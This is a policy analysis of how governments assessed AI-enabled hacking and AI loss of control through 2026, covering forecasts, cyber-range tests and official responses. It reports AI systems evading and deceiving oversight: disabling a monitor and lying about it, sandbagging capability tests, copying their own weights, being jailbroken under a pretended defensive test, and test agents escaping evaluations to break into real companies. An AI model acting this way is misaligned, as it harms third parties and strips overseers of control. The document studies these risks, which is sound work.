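The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that helps organisations defend their networks. Its analysts use both secret intelligence and public sources, and they express likelihood in the fixed terms of the Probability Yardstick. The NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered the next two years, on January 24, 2024, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* on May 7, 2025.

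| Subject | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent and more harmful attacks | Almost certain | Almost certain in the summary, highly likely in the body |
| Where AI helps attackers most | Deceiving people | Finding and exploiting flaws in software (highly likely) |
| Help with finding flaws and writing attacks | Likely but limited, and mostly for groups that are already capable | Almost certain for known flaws, highly likely for unknown ones if the attacker is skilled |
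| Who can use AI in advanced attacks | Highly likely only those with good data, expertise and money | Only highly capable states can use its full potential in the near term |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable | No judgement | Realistic possibility if defences don't improve |
| Judged unlikely | More advanced uses before 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Surprises | Assumes no significant breakthrough | "Technical surprise is likely" |

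In 2024 the analysts thought AI would mainly help attackers deceive people. Criminals could already use it to write emails without the spelling mistakes that often gave them away. The analysts rated how much AI would help three groups, from the most capable states to novices, at each stage of an attack. They gave their top rating, "significant uplift", only once, for novices tricking people into revealing passwords. They expected AI to give little or no help with lateral movement, in which an intruder who controls one computer takes over others on the same network.

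By 2025 official forecasters had shifted their attention from people to software. They thought the most significant development would be AI that helps attackers find flaws in code and write exploits, programs that use those flaws. Attackers already needed only days to exploit a flaw after it became public, and AI would almost certainly shorten that time. An organisation that installs security updates once a month could then be open to attack for weeks at a time.

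The analysts also wrote more about defenders. They expected a "digital divide" between organisations that kept pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that did not. They saw only a remote chance, at most 5 percent, that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027. They also covered attacks on AI systems themselves, which they had left out in 2024.

It is hard to tell from the forecasters' wording of probabilities whether they had become more worried, because they rarely answered the same question twice. They did ask both times whether AI would make attacks more frequent and more harmful, but they had already called that almost certain in 2024, so their estimate could not go any higher.

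The analysts' negative judgements covered very different periods. In January 2024 they called advanced uses of AI unlikely "before 2025", less than a year away, although the assessment as a whole covered two years. Their 2025 judgement that full automation was unlikely ran to 2027. "Unlikely" means a 25 to 35 percent chance on the British scale, so both times the analysts left a considerable chance that they were wrong.

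In 2024, official forecasters also assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in AI. They warned that one could greatly affect the search for unknown flaws, but didn't say how likely it was. In 2025 they replaced the assumption with the sentence "Technical surprise is likely". This was a useful warning but a poor forecast, because they didn't say what kind of surprise, so almost any would have confirmed it.

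### How AISI measures hacking ability

The forecasts contained no figures for what AI models could do. AISI, the British testing body, had been collecting such figures since 2023, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

To measure a trend, the testers use exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. They define each exercise's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. They timed people on more than a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest. Then they calculate the length at which a model's success rate falls to 80 percent. The AI Security Institute put this length at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

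The testers fit an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date:

L(t) = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here L₀ is the length at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 they estimated d at 8 months, and in February 2026 at 4.7 months. Over two years, the length grows eightfold with the older estimate and about 34-fold with the newer one.

Leaving out any single model moves the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5 months. Other researchers' results are similar. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software work in general, using data from METR, an American non-profit. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus, working with ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months for hacking since 2024. But all three estimates measure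 a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so they may share the same faults. The measure is imperfect because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and have no trouble with others that take people hours.

The figure of 4.7 months also predates the models that alarmed governments. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI can't say how much better because its exercises are too easy. Only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, even though the testers limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, the best models succeed so often that the testers can't calculate how long a task these models can complete.

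### The simulated networks

A real attack has many steps, so AISI also built "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. The best known, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network, and testers later tried the Chinese model Kimi K3 on it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

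In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap that large between two equally good versions more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before, so the improvement is probably real. Cooling Tower includes industrial equipment, though the older version had got stuck among the range's ordinary computers.

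The dates of the two tests are misleading because, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Anthropic had already given the stronger version to selected companies on April 7. The first British result therefore understated the capabilities of the version those companies were using.

In other ways the ranges exaggerate what a model could do. The attack begins after someone has gained access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Alarms would matter a great deal in a real attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), by Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, cites a British finding from March 2026 that models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

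The same official figures show that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one eighteen months earlier, and that a full attempt cost only about £65. Spending more would probably bring more success, since Mythos was still making progress on AISI's range when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

AISI concluded that Mythos could take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone had given it access. The testers could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one, and they planned new ranges with monitoring and active defenders to find out.

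### Was the threat overstated?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public. It gave selected organisations access and up to $100 million in credits through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The company said the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

The announcement meets most of Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. It was sudden, it revealed that harm was possible, and most officials learned of it when the public did. Unlike an oil spill, it caused no damage, and the company that built the product chose when to announce it.

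Sceptics such as Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI companies depend heavily on investors' confidence, and that announcements about the dangers of their own products are part of their publicity. Other critics noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on many tests and that its release had not led to a disaster. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

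The developers of curl, a heavily audited software library, gave the sceptics their most concrete evidence. They had already used several AI tools to check curl's code. Mythos found one more flaw, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, answers the sceptics by separating an attacker's two tasks, finding a flaw and then writing an exploit for it. Mythos was clearly a large advance in writing exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Comparisons that put the two models level had used either the weaker, early version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored close to full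 marks.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But companies were also spending much more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch thinks Mythos's main advantage here is raising fewer false alarms. It can check that a flaw is real by writing a working exploit before a person spends time on it.

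The sceptics are therefore right that AI was already good at finding flaws, but Mythos was still a significant change. The lack of a disaster after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence of safety, since attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not notice an intrusion for months. But nobody had yet measured an increase in harm, and the known AI-assisted campaigns mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software.

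### A voluntary framework

An Infosecurity Magazine headline published before late June reported that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury had warned about frontier AI. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund had already warned that attacks on financial institutions could threaten the stability of the whole financial system.

President Trump also gave the Treasury Department a leading role. In his June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to fix first. He also told officials to give rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities easier access to defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

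Trump ordered a classified set of tests to measure the models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and protects the government's secret networks, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could then volunteer to let the government examine their covered models for up to 30 days before they gave them to other trusted partners. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

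The 30 days were a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the president had withdrawn an earlier version over concerns that it would make American AI less competitive. Even so, the law firm Lewis Brisbois called the order a notable departure for an administration that had revoked Biden's AI order on its first day, and attributed the change to the new models.

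Federal agencies also got a shorter deadline for dealing with serious flaws in their own networks. In June the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government systems, cut it to three days. CNA reported that CISA cited the threat from AI.

### Senator Warner's claim

On June 11 Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The Economist reported the remark, and Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* reproduces the passage.

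As the quotation spread online, many people took it to mean an AI system had attacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the agency had used Mythos to probe its own networks in a controlled exercise. Shashank Joshi, The Economist's defence editor, said he had quoted Warner accurately but that the line had lost crucial context on social media, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

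Officials also corrected the senator's phrase "broke into." They said Mythos had found flaws quickly but had not exploited them, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software during testing*, which draws on the Associated Press. If so, the senator's description is wrong.

The claim reached the public third-hand, and the public accounts don't show how serious the flaws were or how much access the NSA's testers gave the model. It is therefore poor evidence of what Mythos could do to a secret network from outside, though it is better evidence of what officials believed. If Warner's account is accurate, the head of the agency that would decide which models were "covered" had been impressed by a test on his own systems.

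### The order of June 12

On the afternoon after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version, with strong safeguards, while Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to approved institutions. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

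Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. The demonstration it had reviewed involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. This turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic admitted that no developer could currently prevent every jailbreak, and argued that a ban on such grounds would stop new releases across the industry.

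A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports of a more serious jailbreak that let users find unknown flaws and write working exploits. The government did not publish its evidence, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified the order.

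Ten days before the order, Trump had said that his framework did not authorise compulsory licences. The Commerce Department's order required one under the department's existing power over exports. Until then, the government had generally not treated a foreigner's use of American software over the internet as an export. According to lawyers cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, it had never before used export controls to stop people from using a running AI model.

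On June 26 the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a licence any longer (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that users around the world would get Fable back the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said that officials had spent two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

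*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This was a request, as Trump's framework intended, but a company is more likely to agree when it has just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski mention reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

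### "The timeline is not years, it is months"

On June 22, the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They wrote that frontier models would probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They urged organisations to use AI to defend themselves, although two of the most capable models, Fable and Mythos, were still switched off.

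Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, was one of the signatories, but unlike his analysts' forecasts, the text uses no terms from the Probability Yardstick and cites no evidence. The signatories wanted to persuade company directors to act, and they admitted that their practical advice, such as installing updates faster and replacing old systems, was not new.

They also did not make clear what would happen within months. CyberScoop took them to mean that advanced hacking abilities would be widely available within the year, which went further than their words but was plausible. If Chinese models trail American ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, as AISI estimated in July, freely downloadable models would catch up with the April version of Mythos between August and November 2026. Kimi K3 had partly caught up by July, when it had completed the 32-step attack once.

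The British forecasts are easier to check, and they were right that advanced uses would not arrive before 2025. The first well-documented case came in September 2025, when Anthropic discovered that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding tool to try to hack about thirty organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded.

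A state backed the group, as the analysts had predicted, but the analysts' reason was wrong. They had thought that advanced attackers would need large stocks of malicious code to train a model. This group used a commercial product and mostly free, simple tools, and it got the model to cooperate by pretending that the work was a defensive security test. The model also moved between computers inside the victims' networks. The analysts had expected AI to give even capable states only minimal help with this task before 2026.

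The 2025 forecast did better. It correctly named the search for software flaws as the most important development. Its judgement that full automation was unlikely still held after the Chinese campaign, because people made a few key decisions and had to check results that the model had exaggerated or invented. The nearest thing to a counterexample came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models got out of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. No criminal or spy had ordered that attack, so it doesn't settle whether the forecast about attackers was right. In December 2026 the forecast still had a year to run, if "to 2027" includes 2027.

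The analysts were most certain that AI would make attacks more frequent and more harmful. This is also the hardest of their judgements to check, because no public count separates attacks that used AI from those that did not.

### What allies learned about dependence

Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but the June order made no exception for Britain or any other ally. The NCSC had predicted a divide between organisations that could defend themselves with AI and those that could not. The order showed that a foreign government could put a whole country in the second group within an afternoon.

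Before Mythos appeared, Leicht had argued in *The Awareness Gap* that the leaders of AI middle powers did not understand how much they would come to depend on American technology. He uses the term "AI middle powers" for advanced economies without a strong AI industry of their own, roughly the G20 countries other than the United States and China.

Leicht's evidence was how other governments reacted to a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, gave eighteen close allies the best access to American chips, and restricted exports of the most advanced closed models. It placed European Union members in different tiers, yet Leicht saw hardly any protest from their leaders. The United Arab Emirates was his one example of a country that understood its position and bargained for better terms. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

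Leicht thought that Washington might next restrict who could use American models over the internet. He considered this a brazen step that the Trump administration was not very inclined to take, but he thought it could well happen. He was less accurate about how middle powers would respond. He expected them to fall behind so gradually that no single piece of news would alarm them. After the June order, France's president warned publicly that European governments could not rely on models that someone else might switch off overnight. But Leicht's own test is whether governments accept difficult trade-offs, and a warning does not require any.

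Leicht and the two Surrey researchers, Woodward and Rogoyski, disagree about what governments will do once they understand the problem. Leicht thinks they will want American chips and models even more, and that the United States therefore gains by making its allies aware of the problem. Woodward and Rogoyski, in a draft published without peer review, expect allies to look for alternatives to American AI. They compare frontier AI to satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

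Much depends on whether countries have an alternative. Europe could afford to build Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, but the cost of training a leading AI model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for such models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore don't recommend that most countries try to build their own. They suggest that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers within their own borders, share the cost of regional projects and keep freely downloadable models in reserve.

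The downloadable models would protect a country from an American order, because nobody can switch off a copy it already has. The failure of US export restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s showed how hard it is to control software that anyone can copy. But the best downloadable models are Chinese, and Beijing could keep future ones in China. A country might end up depending on China instead of the United States, which is one of the outcomes Leicht fears.

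The danger to cyber defence is still mostly in the future. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that most successful intrusions exploit basic security failures, which defenders can fix without a frontier model. The clearest damage they report from the June order was commercial, as companies that had built the models into their daily work had to stop mid-task.

### Three dates for AI-enabled hacking

| | United States | Britain |
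|---|---|---|
| Named | By March 2021, in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence | By November 2023, in the Bletchley Declaration |
| Measured | By September 2025, in CAISI's first comparison of Chinese and American models | From 2023, in AISI's tests |
| Acted on | June 2026, with the order to Anthropic and the three-day deadline for federal agencies | No binding rules for AI developers by September 2026 |

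The American dates for naming and measurement may be later than the true ones, since the NSA does much of its work in secret. The date for action covers two different measures. The Commerce Department withdrew its restriction on models after 18 days, while CISA's deadline applies to the people who run government networks. Leicht had predicted much the same pattern in his essay on wake-up calls.

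## Loss of control, from expert warning to government business

The British forecasts of AI-enabled hacking assumed that a criminal or spy would choose the target and AI would help. In a loss of control, by contrast, the AI system acts without anyone's authority. Until 2026, governments knew of this danger mainly from experts' arguments and laboratory experiments. Then AI agents that American companies were testing got into other organisations' computers, and officials had to decide what kind of problem this was.

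### Three editions of one report

The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 asked for a scientific review of AI, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The UK government published the first version in May 2024 as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). A full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the next one in February 2026.

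About 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominate experts who comment on the drafts. The UK government says, however, that neither governments nor industry influenced the content of the 2025 edition. The three editions are therefore good evidence of what scientists told governments about loss of control, but only weak evidence of what governments believed.

| Edition | When people have lost control | Risk from current systems | How experts divide |
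|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Society can't meaningfully constrain some AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm | Not significant | Implausible, likely, or unlikely but severe enough to consider |
| January 2025 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | Not meaningful, though relevant abilities have grown modestly | Implausible, likely, or of modest likelihood but severe |
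| February 2026 | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | Not immediate, but with early signs of relevant abilities | Implausible, or likely enough to deserve attention |

The last change in the definition is small but important. Suppose an AI system had spread through a country's data centres and engineers could remove it only by shutting them all down for a month. The 2025 wording arguably excludes this case because there would be a clear path to regaining control, but the 2026 wording includes it because that path would be so expensive.

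The stated disagreement changed less than the table suggests. The 2026 edition no longer presents experts who think loss of control is likely as a separate group, but no edition counts how many people hold each view, so the difference may come from tidier drafting.

In 2024 the scientists relied largely on theory. Mathematical models of idealised agents suggest that many would resist interference, because an agent can't reach its goal if someone switches it off. The 2025 edition gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The machine has a reason to keep its owner away from the off switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. But most of the mathematical models assume that an agent's goal is random, whereas developers have considerable influence over the goals their systems acquire.

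Developers can still get the goal wrong. In one experiment, training with human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct but no better at answering correctly. In another, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot.

By 2026 there was more direct evidence. After researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Models also did worse on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

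These results are easy to overinterpret, because an instruction to succeed at all costs encourages bad behaviour and the researchers had left the means to misbehave within reach. Bengio and colleagues concluded that a real loss of control would require a system to combine several such abilities over long periods outside the laboratory, which current systems could not do. Agents still lost track of long tasks, but the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024.

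The 2026 edition also gives more weight to where people use AI. An agent that runs a power grid, has internet access and may spend money can do more damage than a customer service chatbot, even if both use the same model. This focus is useful to governments because they can restrict an agent's access and permissions without first settling whether the model is likely to misbehave.

### What official texts mean by control

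The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the AI Act's systemic risks. It describes the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that this definition does not require the loss to be irreversible. If a developer lost control of a model for an afternoon, the incident could therefore meet the European definition but not the definition in any edition of the international report.

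China's government also adopted the idea in 2025. Its revised national emergency plan included AI safety among the risks officials should prepare for. In September, the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The plan directs officials and the framework is guidance, so neither lets a regulator fine a developer, as the European law does.

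The broadest definition of loss of control is in a bill that the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department evaluate the likelihood of "loss-of-control scenarios", including any in which an AI system "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". Read literally, that covers a shop's chatbot that gives medical advice. By contrast, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, limits the term to cases with no clear path to regaining control.

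Stix and colleagues warn that loose definitions encourage false alarms, which make people doubt the real danger. But under a narrow definition, where control is lost only when nobody can regain it, officials can't confirm a case until it is too late to act, so they need some way to recognise when one is approaching.

### Seven indicators

Intelligence analysts list in advance the behaviour that would come before an attack, which they call indicators, and then record each real sighting as an indication. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a study for the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, applies this method to AI and proposes seven indicators.

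| Indicator | What analysts would look for |
|---|---|
| Scheming | A system pursues a hidden goal while appearing to obey |
| Manipulation | It picks out and exploits vulnerable users or its own operators |
| Deception | It regularly gives people false beliefs, by misstatement or omission |
| Self-preservation | It avoids shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | It obtains access, permissions or human help beyond its limits |
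| Goal misgeneralisation | It competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, as with the coin |
| Drift | Its behaviour gradually moves away from what its developers intended |

The warning scale runs from level 0, with no indicators, to level 5, when people's means of control have failed and harm is widespread. At level 1, researchers see the behaviour only in experiments or controlled evaluations. Isolated incidents in real use raise the level to 2, and consistent patterns in different products raise it to 3. Level 4 applies when there are widespread incidents, measurable harm, strategic concealment, or three or more indicators in a single case.

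Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that each of the seven indicators had already appeared, in experiments or in real use, but concede that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. Both can be true because an indicator can appear in a weak or harmless form. Officials can therefore learn little from an indicator's presence until someone sets a threshold for how strong it has to be, and the framework doesn't set one.

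The indicators also overlap. A model that hides a goal to avoid replacement could count as scheming, deception and self-preservation. An official who counted that one behaviour as three indicators would reach level 4 too easily.

The study's main argument for action, which depends less on the indicators, is that even a 5 percent chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a security priority. The study doesn't claim that the chance is 5 percent, and the international report shows that experts have no agreed way to estimate it.

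### The Canadian exercise

A government can also prepare for a danger by imagining it in detail. On March 26, 2025, about 30 intelligence officials, researchers and people from AI companies spent a day in Ottawa working through scenarios. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, hosted the meeting with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published a summary, *AI National Security Scenarios*, in 2026.

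The organisers varied how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the front, which gave them five scenarios for 2030. In the mildest, AI hardly improves but becomes easier to control, and the main danger is misuse. In the next, people can mostly control advanced AI but hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose influence. The other three involve artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In one, two or more rival systems obey their owners, which raises the risk of an extremely fast war. In another, there is a single obedient system, and the risk is global tyranny. A superintelligence escapes control altogether only in the last scenario, where it threatens human survival.

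Better control would remove only one of these dangers. A government that solved the technical problem would still have to decide whom the AI should obey. The recommendations therefore include checks on company chiefs and political leaders as well as research on control.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota also recommend that governments prevent anyone from developing human-level or superintelligent AI until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. This goes much further than any government in this history has gone, and it wasn't Canadian policy. The published views are the authors' own, not necessarily the participants'. The organisers chose the scenarios to bring out neglected dangers, so the exercise can't show how likely those dangers are. Still, a department close to the prime minister thought a rogue superintelligence worth a day of intelligence officials' time, about a year before the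 first known break-ins by AI agents under test.

### What the agents did in 2026

From July 11 to 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The non-profit METR investigated the attack and reported in August that some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined in. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. According to 444's *Trump az amerikai hírszerzés vezetőjét nevezte ki AI-cárnak* (2026), agents later attacked OpenAI's own systems too.

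Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Officials could read about the attack within days, but they depended on OpenAI to tell them that no human attacker was behind it.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth case in September. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing a New York Times report, says Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in October that officials had "immediately" told Anthropic to help the organisations affected. He didn't say when or from whom officials had learned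 of the incidents.

Britain's AISI had its own evidence from pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which The Next Web covered on September 28. The testers switched off the model's safeguards against hacking and ran it in a simulation. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version of Astra has the safeguards, but AISI was now measuring what models do unasked as well as what they can do.

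Most of the other evidence came from the companies whose agents had caused the incidents. The longest known delay was at Anthropic, where more than three months passed between the earliest break-in and the disclosure. A government that wants to respond within days would need either to require companies to report such incidents or to have its own means of detecting them.

The events also quickly dated the international report, which had judged in February that current systems could not combine several control-related abilities over long periods in the real world. In July, hundreds of agents coordinated, left their test and attacked a real company over three days. As far as is known, they did not evade people for long or resist a shutdown, so the report's judgement about loss of control still held, though by a smaller margin than a reader in February would have expected.

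### Grading an incident

Stix and colleagues offer a scale for judging how serious such an event is. They placed 12 scenarios from the research literature on two axes. Severity is how many people an event harms and how badly, and persistence is how difficult it is to stop the harm. Because neither is easy to measure, they used economic damage as a rough substitute for both. The result is three grades:

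- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that American security agencies use for national-level events
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost
- **Strict loss of control:** permanent and maximally severe, meaning human extinction

The visa applications are easy to classify as a deviation. Their severity was low, since the 20 unfinished forms took up some staff time and perhaps required some repairs to the website. Their persistence was also low, because Anthropic could stop the tests the agents were running in, and officials could discard the forms. To reach the next grade, agents would have had to do something like disable the visa system for months and resist every attempt to remove them.

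The Hugging Face attack was more serious, but it would probably get the same grade, because nobody has shown nationwide damage. If the same agents had behaved the same way but reached a hospital network or a power company, the attack might have counted as bounded loss of control. A scale based on damage is good for deciding the size of an emergency response, but it undervalues near misses, which are often the best warning.

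The incidents look more alarming on the Institute for Security and Technology's scale. Agents from different companies had got into outside systems in similar ways, which looks like level 3, and the real harm caused by the attack on Hugging Face could justify level 4. But the higher levels refer to products in use, while level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations. An evaluation in which agents get into a real company's network fits neither description.

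### How governments responded

Hawley opened a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in early September. On September 30 an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating the leading AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it can't have begun as a response to the breach.

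On September 12 Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Both men briefed the UN Security Council on September 23. President Trump dismissed the calls. According to 444, he attributed them to very negative forces and said in effect that whoever wins in AI wins.

He did agree to talk to China. On September 25, after his summit with President Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The Americans called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could matter a great deal if AI agents from one country attacked systems in the other, because the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate.

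On September 29, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls and outside assessments to make sure their systems work as designed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no limits that a court could enforce, and according to 444, the companies can more or less choose their own auditors.

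Five days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Clayton in charge. The president's announcement, in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), tasks it with keeping America ahead in AI and protecting Americans' interests. Its other leaders are the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office. Báo Mới's *Giám đốc Cơ quan Tình báo Quốc gia Mỹ lãnh đạo* adds that the Force must report within 120 days, or by about February 1, 2027. It must review how the government learns of AI-related breaches and incidents, and propose improvements within existing powers.

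The Force met for the first time on October 15 and formed three committees, according to VOV's *Mỹ cảnh báo nguy cơ gián điệp trong cuộc đua trí tuệ*. One monitors and responds to risks, another handles critical infrastructure and cooperation with business, and the third handles law enforcement and accountability. The president's science advisers will also study AI's risks, drawing on Nobel laureates, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

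Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 3 elections. Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, expects them to start investigations after the new Congress convenes in January. The Force's report would then reach a president who opposes strict rules and a Congress with less reason to defer to him.

### Loss of control, or something more familiar?

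Much evidence suggests that American officials treated a new problem as a version of older ones. On October 16 Clayton told CNBC that AI "amplifies" existing cyber risks. He warned of espionage and said that the United States had to stay ahead of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). His main example was a Saudi employee of OpenAI whom the FBI had arrested on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a company meeting room. Prosecutors had charged him with illegal eavesdropping, not spying.

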